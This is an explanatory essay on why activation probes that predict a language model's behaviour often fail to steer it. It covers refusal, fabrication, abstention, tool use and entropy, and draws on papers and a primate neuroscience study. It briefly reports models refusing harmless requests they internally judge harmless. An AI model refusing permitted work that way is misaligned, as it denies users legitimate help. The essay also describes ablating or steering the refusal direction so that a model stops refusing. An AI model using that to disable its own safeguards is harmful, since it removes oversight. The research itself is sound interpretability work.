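The signal in the coin machine did not control the behaviour because no causal path led from the signal to the behaviour. A language model can contain many signals like this, because most of what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there. Information can therefore remain in the activations after the last layer that uses it, or without any layer using it at all.

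### Four causal structures

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, and a probe along some direction w predicts such refusals accurately. There are at least four ways w could predict refusals without influencing them.

The signal along w may predict refusals only because the two share a cause. For example, the word "poison" may lead some parts of the network to add a chemistry signal to the residual stream, and other parts to add a danger signal. Later layers produce a refusal because of the danger signal, and use the chemistry signal only to choose technical vocabulary. If most of the dangerous requests in the dataset involve chemistry, the chemistry signal predicts refusals, but strengthening it only makes the text more technical.

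The signal may instead result from a decision the model has already made. Suppose that once the earlier layers have determined that the model will refuse, a later layer adds a signal that makes the wording apologetic. This signal predicts refusals because the decision to refuse causes it, and removing it would make the refusal blunter without preventing it. Similarly, a probe that reads the activations just after the model has written "I'm sorry" will predict refusals very accurately, but changing those activations can't prevent the words already written.

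A network could also hold two copies of the danger signal along different directions, with later layers using only one. Both copies predict refusals, so a probe may well detect the copy that has no effect on them.

A model may also contain information that its later layers don't use. For example, its activations might encode the tense of a request even though nothing that produces the answer uses the tense. Tense would then predict refusals only in a dataset where harmful and harmless requests happened to differ in tense.

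These structures overlap, since later layers may also ignore a trace or a by-product. The differences matter because they suggest where else to intervene, such as at the shared cause, an earlier layer or the other copy. Recorded activations alone can't show which structure is present.

Choosing the most accurate probe may even favour traces of a decision over its causes. Each cause usually accounts for only part of the decision, whereas a trace records the result, so the trace will often predict it better.

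### Decision signals in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists have found a case that looks like this. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues trained two rhesus macaques to judge which way a patterned patch was drifting and to report the answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing gradually rises or falls during a trial. LIP firing changes faster when the motion is stronger, as if the neurons were adding up evidence.

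Katz and colleagues measured how well individual neurons predicted the monkey's choice on trials with identical stimuli. Their measure, an AUROC that neuroscientists call choice probability, averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. LIP neurons predicted the choice better on average, and this alone would suggest intervening in LIP rather than MT.

Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Silencing part of MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions. Silencing part of LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant. The drug did work in LIP. Electrodes confirmed that it had silenced neurons there, and the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often in a separate task where they could look at either one. The researchers suggest that the decision signals in LIP may be feedback from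 elsewhere in the brain, which would make them a trace of the decision rather than a cause of it.

Other researchers dispute the extent of this. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys and analysed the earliest trials separately. In the first 100 trials, the monkeys made fewer choices towards the affected side. This bias faded over a few hundred trials although the neurons stayed silent, so other parts of the brain had presumably compensated. Compensation is also a problem for ablation in language models. UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes another experiment in which silencing LIP impaired decisions, and argues that the 2016 study tested only the area's role in planning movements.

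LIP therefore probably contributes to some decisions. But Jeurissen and colleagues found mainly a bias towards one side, with no consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. In the task that Katz and colleagues used, inactivating the area that predicted choices better still had far less effect than inactivating the other area.

### A second copy along another direction

Attention gives transformers an easy way to make copies. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that does nothing except add information about the previous token to the current one:

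new activation = t + A·(t of the previous token)

Here t is a token's activation before the layer, and A is a matrix that rotates vectors into a different part of the space to keep the two tokens' information separate. If the model represents toxic content along a direction v, the layer's output can represent toxicity in the current token along v and toxicity in the previous token along Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo" features.

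Suppose v = (1, 0) and Av = (0, 1). Researchers often train a probe at the last token of the prompt. If that token is a harmless word such as "the", toxicity can show up there only through the previous token, so the probe learns the direction (0, 1). The probe may predict very well whether the model is about to write something toxic.

Suppose that the toxicity of the next word is 0.9 times the first entry plus 0.1 times the second, because the current word matters more than the one before it. A toxic word that follows a harmless one has the activation (1, 0), which gives a toxicity of 0.9. Subtracting the probe's direction at every token changes this activation to (1, −1) and lowers the toxicity only to 0.8, whereas subtracting v would lower it to 0.

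A probe trained on many different tokens would find a direction closer to v + Av, which also may not be the best direction for steering. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the most effective intervention would probably subtract both copies, v and Av, in unequal amounts, and that only experiments could determine those amounts.

They use this example to explain why a representation can predict behaviour without controlling it, a discrepancy that several research groups had already reported. They accept that the discrepancy is not surprising in itself, because a probe can pick up any redundant or accidental correlation, but they suggest that copying could make it especially common in transformers. This is a plausibility argument, which they describe as speculative. One piece of evidence for it would be a single linear map that matches many apparently redundant features in a real model with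 one another.

### Information that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that training gives them no reason to use. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, both main verbs were always in the past tense, so tense could not help the network tell the three answers apart. In other versions, every subject or every object was singular.

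After training, they probed the networks' sentence vectors for the property on new sentences where it did vary. For comparison, they trained networks on equally large samples in which the property had not been held constant. These are the probe accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

| Property | Word-sum network, property varied | Word-sum network, property constant | Recurrent network, property varied | Recurrent network, property constant |
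|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Subject singular or plural | 76.6% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Object singular or plural | 75.5% | 74.4% | 72.7% | 72.8% |

(The word-sum network adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, and the recurrent one reads the words in order.)

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, since earlier training on other text had already encoded tense and number in them. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64%, which is still above chance. Again, it made little difference whether tense had varied during training.

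They also built an artificial task from strings of letters, where the correct answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place in a random half of the strings. A probe could detect c well above chance, although c was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less information about c while doing the task equally well, which suggests that spare capacity in the representation partly explains why networks keep information they don't need.

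These were small networks of a kind that predates transformers. The probes were not linear, so the information may not have lain along one direction. The results show that a probe can read a property even when training never rewarded its use. But Ravichander and colleagues didn't intervene on the sentence vectors, so they didn't rule out that the property affected the output.

When a language model is trained on all kinds of text, almost any property of a text helps it predict the next word in some contexts. Its later layers are therefore more likely to leave a property unused on some prompts than on all of them.

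### How much does a push change the output?

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for the effect of a small push on a particular prompt. They measure how strongly the model expresses a concept by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that express it. For refusal, these might include "cannot" and "won't". Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to token y, and let r(y) be 1 if y expresses the concept and 0 otherwise. The total is then the sum of r(y)p(y). The derivation has four steps:

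1. The later layers turn the activation into a score for each token, called a logit. A small push v changes the logits by approximately s = Jv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) records how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The change in p(y) is approximately p(y)(s(y) − s̄), where s̄ is the average of s weighted by the probabilities.
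3. Adding these changes over the concept's tokens gives the sum of r(y)p(y)(s(y) − s̄). This is the covariance of r and s, with each token weighted by its probability.
4. Any covariance equals the two standard deviations multiplied by the correlation.

The result is

change in the concept's probability ≈ sd(s) × sd(r) × corr(r, s)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

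Capacity, sd(s), measures how unevenly the push changes the logits of the tokens the model might write. It is zero if the later layers don't use the direction, or if the push raises every logit equally, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Responsiveness, sd(r), depends on the prompt and the concept but not on the push. If the concept's tokens have total probability P, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is 50%, and falls towards zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain.

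Alignment, corr(r, s), lies between −1 and 1. It is high if the push mainly raises the logits of the concept's tokens, and negative if it raises the logits of other tokens more.

In this invented example, the next token can only be "cannot", "Sure" or "Here", and "cannot" expresses the concept, refusal. The three tokens have probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% in the first and last rows, and 0.1%, 66.6% and 33.3% in the middle row.

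| Probability of "cannot" | Change in the logits of "cannot", "Sure", "Here" | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in the probability of "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.5, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.87 | +4.8 points |
| 0.1% | +0.5, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | +0.05 points |
| 10% | +0.1, +0.5, −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.22 | −1.8 points |

The same changes in the logits have about a ninetieth of the effect when a refusal is already very unlikely. Responsiveness, capacity and alignment all drop because each weights tokens by their probability, so the factors are not fully independent. In the last row, the push raises the logit of "cannot" but makes a refusal less likely, because it raises the logit of "Sure" more.

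The formula distinguishes reasons why a predictive direction might fail to control behaviour. If later layers don't use a signal, its capacity is low. The chemistry signal could have high capacity, since it changes the vocabulary, but poor alignment with refusal. Even a direction that later layers do use for refusal will have little effect on a prompt where refusing would make no sense, because responsiveness is low there.

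### Measuring the three factors

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) and 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, they used another language model to generate sentences that expressed it and neutral sentences. They used these sentences to compute a mean difference and train a probe. They counted a token as expressing the concept if it appeared only in the concept sentences.

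The output was sensitive to relatively few directions. Their effective number would be k if the output responded equally to k directions and not at all to the rest. Its median was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions also changed with the context. The probes' directions had only 38% more capacity than random ones, whereas the mean differences had 90% more.

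To test responsiveness, researchers pushed the activations as hard as they could while keeping the text fluent. About 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5% before the push. Random directions behaved the same way, so the limit seems to come from the context, not the choice of direction. The limit is looser than it sounds, though, because 2.5% of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens is still thousands of tokens.

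For alignment, they calculated the best direction for promoting a concept in each context separately. A concept's best directions in different contexts were nearly at right angles in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in later layers too. One context's best direction, when used in another context, had at most 40% of the alignment of the direction calculated for that context.

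They then steered with mean differences on 16,000 passages of web text, and compared cases in which each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, the push could make the concept less likely. Some of this is inevitable because the formula multiplies the factors. But the formula is exact only for tiny pushes, and the factors might not have varied this much on ordinary text. In all four models, exactly one factor was low in 26% to 31% of the compared cases.

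One example uses the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Researchers pushed the model's activations along the mean difference for "green" at different positions and calculated the effect on the probability that the next word would be "green". The last position had the highest capacity, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at "green", seven positions earlier, had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last position.

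When the models wrote longer passages, steering only at the quarter of positions where the formula predicted the largest effect improved a combined score for concept and fluency by an average of 44% compared with steering at the same number of random positions.

### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva used the capacity measurements to build "causal probes". For each concept, they averaged the output's sensitivity over the training examples, kept the 128 directions with the highest capacity, and trained an ordinary logistic probe restricted to combinations of those directions. This prevents the probe from relying on information that the later layers barely use.

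Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the steering score rose by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. A good part of what an ordinary probe learns therefore contributes little to control, and the probe can lose it without predicting much less accurately.

Causal probes improved on ordinary probes, but they often steered only about as well as the mean difference, which takes much less computation. The restriction also deals only with capacity, averaged over many contexts. It can't make a concept plausible on a prompt where it isn't, and it doesn't ensure that a fixed direction is well aligned on every prompt.

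### Features that reflect the input and features that change the output

Some researchers look for directions without labelled examples by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active. They may then steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, which assumes that a feature's effect matches the text that activates it.

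In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested this assumption by giving each feature two scores. For both, they first passed the feature's direction straight to the model's final step and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most.

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which are also on this list.
- The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes a token on the list more likely after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

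One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect. Strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature therefore influenced the output, but not by making the model write "primary". A feature in layer 22 for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

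Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that commonly accompanies the expected one, such as "lenses" for a "contact" feature.

They then kept only features with high output scores and tested them on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and obedience to the instruction. Scores run from 0 to 2:

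| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Mean difference | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that AxBench reported. Compared with their own rerun, choosing features by output score improved the result by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The selected features also cover only some of the concepts, whereas the scores for the other methods are averages over all of them. Even so, the choice of features clearly matters, and the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to how well it will steer the model.

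The output score suits concepts that correspond to particular words. A feature that made a model more honest might score low, since no list of 20 tokens captures honesty. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, perhaps because they affect the output through several later steps.

### Partial influence

A direction can also affect the later layers without being enough to change the answer. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight models yes-or-no questions about imaginary situations that contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a probe on ordinary questions, then applied it to 80 of the imaginary-situation questions. The probe read the correct answer from the activations at least 96.9% of the time in every model, but the models' own answers were correct only 35% to 53% of the time.

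In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Ding and Zhang removed the direction that distinguished ordinary questions from versions with cause and effect swapped. This reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two versions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. So the later layers use this direction. But changing the component along it by up to two standard deviations shifted the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect in a test of this size.

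Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But the activation came from a layer near the end of the model's 28, so the replacement may mostly have copied over an answer the model had already computed for the other question.

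## What happened when researchers pushed activations along predictive directions?

Some predictive directions control behaviour well. The best-known example is refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues compared chat models' activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference between the mean activations separated the two kinds of request, and that removing this direction from the activations also stopped the models from refusing. This led many researchers to expect that other predictive directions would control behaviour too.

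### Output format

Galeone and colleagues tested this expectation on two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model with 26 layers. One was output format. When asked for JSON, a common data format, the model always wrapped it in a code fence, the marks that set off code in a document.

The researchers computed a direction from the model's output weights by subtracting the output vector for the fence from the output vector for the brace that opens clean JSON. The activations' inner product with this direction distinguished fenced runs from clean ones. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fence on all 32 test queries, which were simple sums, and every answer was still correct and valid JSON. The push had no effect at strengths below 2.5 and always worked above 3.5, a strength at which the added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation. None of the 100 random directions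 or the ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens affected the fence.

One direction therefore both detected and controlled the behaviour, but a probe might not have found it. By construction, the direction raises the score of the brace relative to the fence, and the researchers added it in the last few layers, so its success was unsurprising. The mean difference in activations between fenced and clean runs was nearly perpendicular to this direction, so anyone starting from recorded activations would have found a different vector.

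### Confidence and abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examined when models decline to answer. The researchers asked each four-option factual question twice, the second time with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or topic. The other models gave similar results.

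For the steering experiment they used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to researchers. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated a margin for each, which was Gemma's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations of 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions. These are the results on 500 other questions at the greatest strength in each direction (the last two rows follow from the first two):

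| | Pushed towards low confidence | Pushed towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 14% | 43% |

This is a large effect for a vector at most 6% as long as the activation vector. It changed how often Gemma answered, and about half of the extra answers were right.

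It's less clear that confidence produced the effect. The margin includes the abstain option (option five), so the vector may partly be a direction for choosing that option. Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining towards the real answers. But Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every real answer. Shifting probability away from that option is therefore almost the same as abstaining less, and can hardly count as a separate cause.

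*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adds some support from Gemma 4. It took a direction for the confidence that the model states in words and removed the part shared with a direction for correctness. Pushing activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction still made the model abstain more. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

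### Tool calls

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered whether models call tools. They instructed five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to start each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The steering vector was the mean difference between activations at reasoning headings and at tool headings, and they added it just before the model chose a heading.

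Steering along the direction reduced tool calls in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and ablating it increased them in all 15. On maths problems, steering reduced the average number of tool calls from 3.90 to 0.56 for Mistral-7B and from 3.53 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-70B.

However, pushing the models to make fewer tool calls usually made their answers worse. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points on maths and by 10 to 14 points on questions about current facts, for which the models needed to search. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on the current-facts questions fell by 12 points even though it made no fewer calls, so at least some of that loss was probably a side effect of the push, not a result of doing without tools.

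Chen and colleagues also trained a probe on the largest model, and the probe distinguished code headings from reasoning headings with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering with the probe's direction left an average of 1.235 tool calls per maths problem, compared with 0.235 when steering with the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark found the same pattern for truth in a smaller model.

### Invented countries and treaties

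The second behaviour Galeone and colleagues studied was fabrication. If someone asks Gemma 2-2B-it for the capital of Norlandia, which doesn't exist, it often makes one up. The researchers wrote 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe and the mean difference each separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. But when the researchers added the mean difference to the activations, the model refused less often and fabricated more.

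The researchers suggest that the mean difference had picked up how the questions were worded. The tokens it promoted were an incoherent mixture, with no obvious link to refusing. One SAE feature was also a good detector, active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't increase refusals either.

A direction from the output weights worked better. It favoured cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". Pushing along it reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, and the model didn't refuse any of the real questions. The researchers then tilted this direction 15 degrees towards one that favoured words of refusal, such as "cannot", and tried it on 115 new questions:

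| Questions | Refused without steering | Refused with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible inventions, such as a "Treaty of Valmora" (30) | 13% | 60% |
| Real (55) | 0 questions | 1 question |

The tilt itself may have contributed little, because in an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the untilted direction produced 17 refusals and the tilted one produced 18. The same intervention had little effect on the larger Gemma 2-9B.

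The researchers steered both of Gemma 2-2B-it's behaviours best with directions they had built from the words they wanted the model to say. The directions that best distinguished recorded activations for invented things from those for real things were of little use for steering.

### Paper losses and realised losses

*Representation Without Control* concerns the realisation effect in human risk-taking. People tend to take bigger risks to win back a loss on paper, but smaller ones after they have settled the loss. The researchers calculated a mean difference between Gemma 3 4B's activations on 756 pairs of prompts, in which an outcome was either still open or already settled. This difference also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts, including some that another model had written.

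The researchers then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked it to choose a level of risk and a stake between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in both was zero at every steering strength. The average stake rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed activations towards "settled", and by 12 francs when they pushed them towards "open". If the direction controlled the stake, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects.

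This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the direction did not predict the stake well either. Before steering, prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along the direction had stakes 84 francs higher. Adjusting for the type of prompt reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was not distinguishable from zero. Most of the direction's association with the stake therefore came from the mix of prompts, although the direction did predict whether an outcome was settled.

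The model also did poorly when asked for the information directly. It classified outcomes as open or settled with 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Steering along the direction that encoded this distinction had a small effect on its answers. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of outcomes it called settled from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%.

### Correcting medical answers

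Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested whether steering can correct a model's wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu focused on wrong answers to questions the model got right at least 60% of the time, and called these failures "overthinking".

A probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.672. That isn't very good, since always choosing the more common class would give 66.7% accuracy. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

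Liu tried 29 ways of steering, varying the vectors, layers, strengths and number of directions, and ran most of them on all 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering each answer with the vector for its apparent type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The worst result, a drop of 12.1 points, came from pushing activations along the direction from wrong answers in general towards correct ones.

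Between 38% and 56% of answers changed in the runs where Liu compared them, so the pushes were not too weak to matter. Liu also steered refusals with the same code, which suggests that the code worked.

One likely reason for the failure is that the probe read the activation at the end of a finished answer. A probe for overthinking was right only 54.4% of the time at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The signal therefore forms as the model reasons, and may be a result of reasoning that has already gone wrong. However, Liu also tried vectors taken from the end of the question, and these didn't help either.

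Liu's explanation is that the model uses the same directions to reason. The overthinking direction overlapped heavily with the general direction from wrong to correct answers, so pushing along it might also disturb the reasoning. A small trained network that altered the activations non-linearly did slightly better than the fixed vectors. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points.

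The activations were still useful for prediction. Liu used a probe for correctness to set aside the 40% of answers most likely to be wrong, and accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher. Asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on all the questions by 7.4 points, but took ten times as much computation.

### Entropy and surprise

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared two quantities in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, entropy and surprise. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities for the next token. It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats (a unit of entropy) when two tokens are equally likely. Surprise measures how improbable the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. Both can be read from the activations. G. and Lindsey grouped activations by the value of each quantity, averaged each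 group, and steered activations towards those averages.

Steering across the range of entropy targets, from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the entropy of the model's output by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats in web text. But steering towards higher surprise raised the output entropy by roughly as much as the targets differed.

Despite its name, the entropy representation may only predict what the later layers will do, rather than control entropy. A surprising token, however, is a reason for less certainty about what comes next. G. and Lindsey saw the same relation between surprise and entropy when they changed the text instead of the activations. The less likely the token they added, the more the entropy of the next prediction tended to rise.

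However, the two steering tests were not equivalent. The surprise test changed layers 0 to 39 of the model's 80, with pushes half as long as the distance to each target. The entropy test used pushes three times as long relative to that distance, but only at layers 4 to 20, so the test would have missed an effect that begins after layer 20. Each test used only eight or ten texts per condition.

### The right place but not enough control

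*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) shows that steering can fall short even at a place in the network known to matter. The model was a tiny transformer with 25.7 million parameters, trained to work out causal effects from data. In some problems, a hidden common cause distorted the correlation, and the model's answers followed the correlation even though its activations contained information about the causal structure.

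Xun first took activations from a matching run in which the model behaved as desired and patched them in at the text positions that held the data. Of 608 problems, 48 were suitable for this test, and in those, patching at the best site produced an average of 89% of the desired change in behaviour.

Xun then tried to get the same result by adding a vector at that site. For each problem, the vector was the difference between the average activation with the data blanked out and the average with the data intact. To measure success, Xun fitted a line to the model's answers against the true causal effects. A perfect model's line would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A high intercept means something other than the causal effect is shifting the answers in one direction.

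| | No push | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.264 |
| Slope | 0.824 | 0.677 | 0.572 |

Xun had decided in advance that the intercept must fall to 0.08 or less, but it stayed at more than three times that level. Even the partial improvement is doubtful, because at full strength the intercept and the slope both fell by about 31%, as they would if the push merely made every answer smaller.

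Patching gave each position its own new activation, whereas steering added the same average vector at every position, so steering could not convey anything that differed between positions. This may explain much of the gap between their results, but Xun tested the two methods on different sets of problems and tried only two steering strengths.

Xun originally planned to steer the model only when a detector indicated that it needed steering. The detector performed well in calibration, but in the final test it never triggered in 2,400 runs on problems that needed steering, and it triggered in about 7% of runs on ordinary problems. The detector had failed to predict when steering was needed, so the system behaved exactly like the unsteered model on those 2,400 runs.

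### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers have often used the refusal direction to measure how harmful a request is. This works on typical data because the model refuses the harmful requests and accepts the harmless ones. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in a talk on their work that a direction separating these groups might therefore encode harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. Zhao and colleagues also report that a model may internally judge an instruction to be harmless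 and refuse it anyway.

One representation can therefore predict a behaviour well while a different one controls it. Suppose an operator wants to stop a model from refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. A harmfulness probe might predict refusals almost perfectly on typical data. But if the model already represents this question as harmless and refuses for another reason, lowering the harmfulness score will probably do little, and the operator needs to change activations along the refusal direction instead.

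A model that comes to see a request as harmful will presumably refuse it more often, so harmfulness, unlike the signal in the coin machine, is one of the causes of refusal. It is a less direct cause than the refusal direction, and it can't explain why a model refuses requests it considers harmless.

### Detection and steering for 500 concepts

Most of these experiments concern one or two behaviours, but *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers used two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. They measured steering with the 0-to-2 rating described earlier. For each concept, they chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the result on the other half.

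These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
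| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

(The first principal component is the direction along which the activations for a concept vary most.)

The first three methods detected concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. The probe steered slightly worse than the first principal component, even though it was far better at detecting concepts. Choosing SAE features for how well they detected a concept raised their detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made them slightly worse at steering.

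Training a vector to steer does not guarantee control either. A vector trained only to make the model more likely to produce example responses containing the concept had the worst steering score. The direction trained for both tasks did much better but still scored well below asking for the concept in the prompt. The gap was wide on the larger model, where the direction scored 0.630 and 0.401 and prompting scored more than 1.07.

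The scores are low partly because the benchmark combines its three ratings in a way that lets one bad rating pull down the whole score. The figures for SAE features may also be too low, because Arad and colleagues got better scores when they reran them. Neither problem explains why the probe and the mean difference steer so differently, since Wu and colleagues tested both in the same way.

### Pushes that work backwards on some prompts

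An average effect can hide many failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered the chat version of Llama-2-7B with mean-difference vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset concerned a trait or attitude, and each question had one answer that matched it and one that did not. They trained each vector on 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, measuring how much steering raised the score of the matching answer relative to the other.

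The researchers built the steering vectors in seven ways, such as with and without an instruction in the training prompts. Averaged across all datasets, every version moved the model in the intended direction. But on about a third of the questions, steering made the answer that matched the target behaviour less likely. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

Tan and colleagues had reported a similar rate of reversals in 2024, on the same model and datasets. They also found that success depends mainly on the dataset, and Braun and colleagues agree. Vectors built in different ways from the same questions sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well. Choosing a trait that was easy to steer improved steering much more than changing the training prompts did.

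These reversals don't fit a purely linear account, in which the same push would have the same effect on every question. One possible explanation is that the vector partly encodes the form of an answer. If it makes "Yes" more likely, for example, pushing along it will produce more answers that match the trait when the matching answer is "Yes", and fewer when it is "No". Another is that the effect of the same push on later layers depends on the context, as Shafran and Geva found.

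A reversal on a third of prompts is a serious problem for an operator, because a direction that makes a model more honest on average may make it less honest on the questions where honesty matters most.

Steering worked better, and reversed less often, on datasets where the activations for matching and non-matching answers were well separated along the mean difference. So how well a direction predicts can partly indicate how well it will steer, at least when the direction is a mean difference and the comparison is between datasets.

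### What the successes have in common

Steering worked most clearly when the model was choosing between a few responses it could already give, such as refusing or complying, writing a brace or a fence, answering or abstaining, and calling a tool or continuing to reason. The model often makes these choices within a token or two, close to where the researchers intervened. Chen and colleagues suggest that their steering worked for this reason, because the headings concentrate the decision to call a tool into a single token. Correcting a medical answer is different because the model has to get several steps of reasoning right, and a fixed vector contains none of them.

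There is evidence against this conjecture. All 36 datasets that Braun and colleagues used ask for a choice between two short answers, but steering hardly worked on some of them. Deciding whether to refuse a question about Norlandia is also a simple choice, and pushing activations along the mean difference made the model choose worse.

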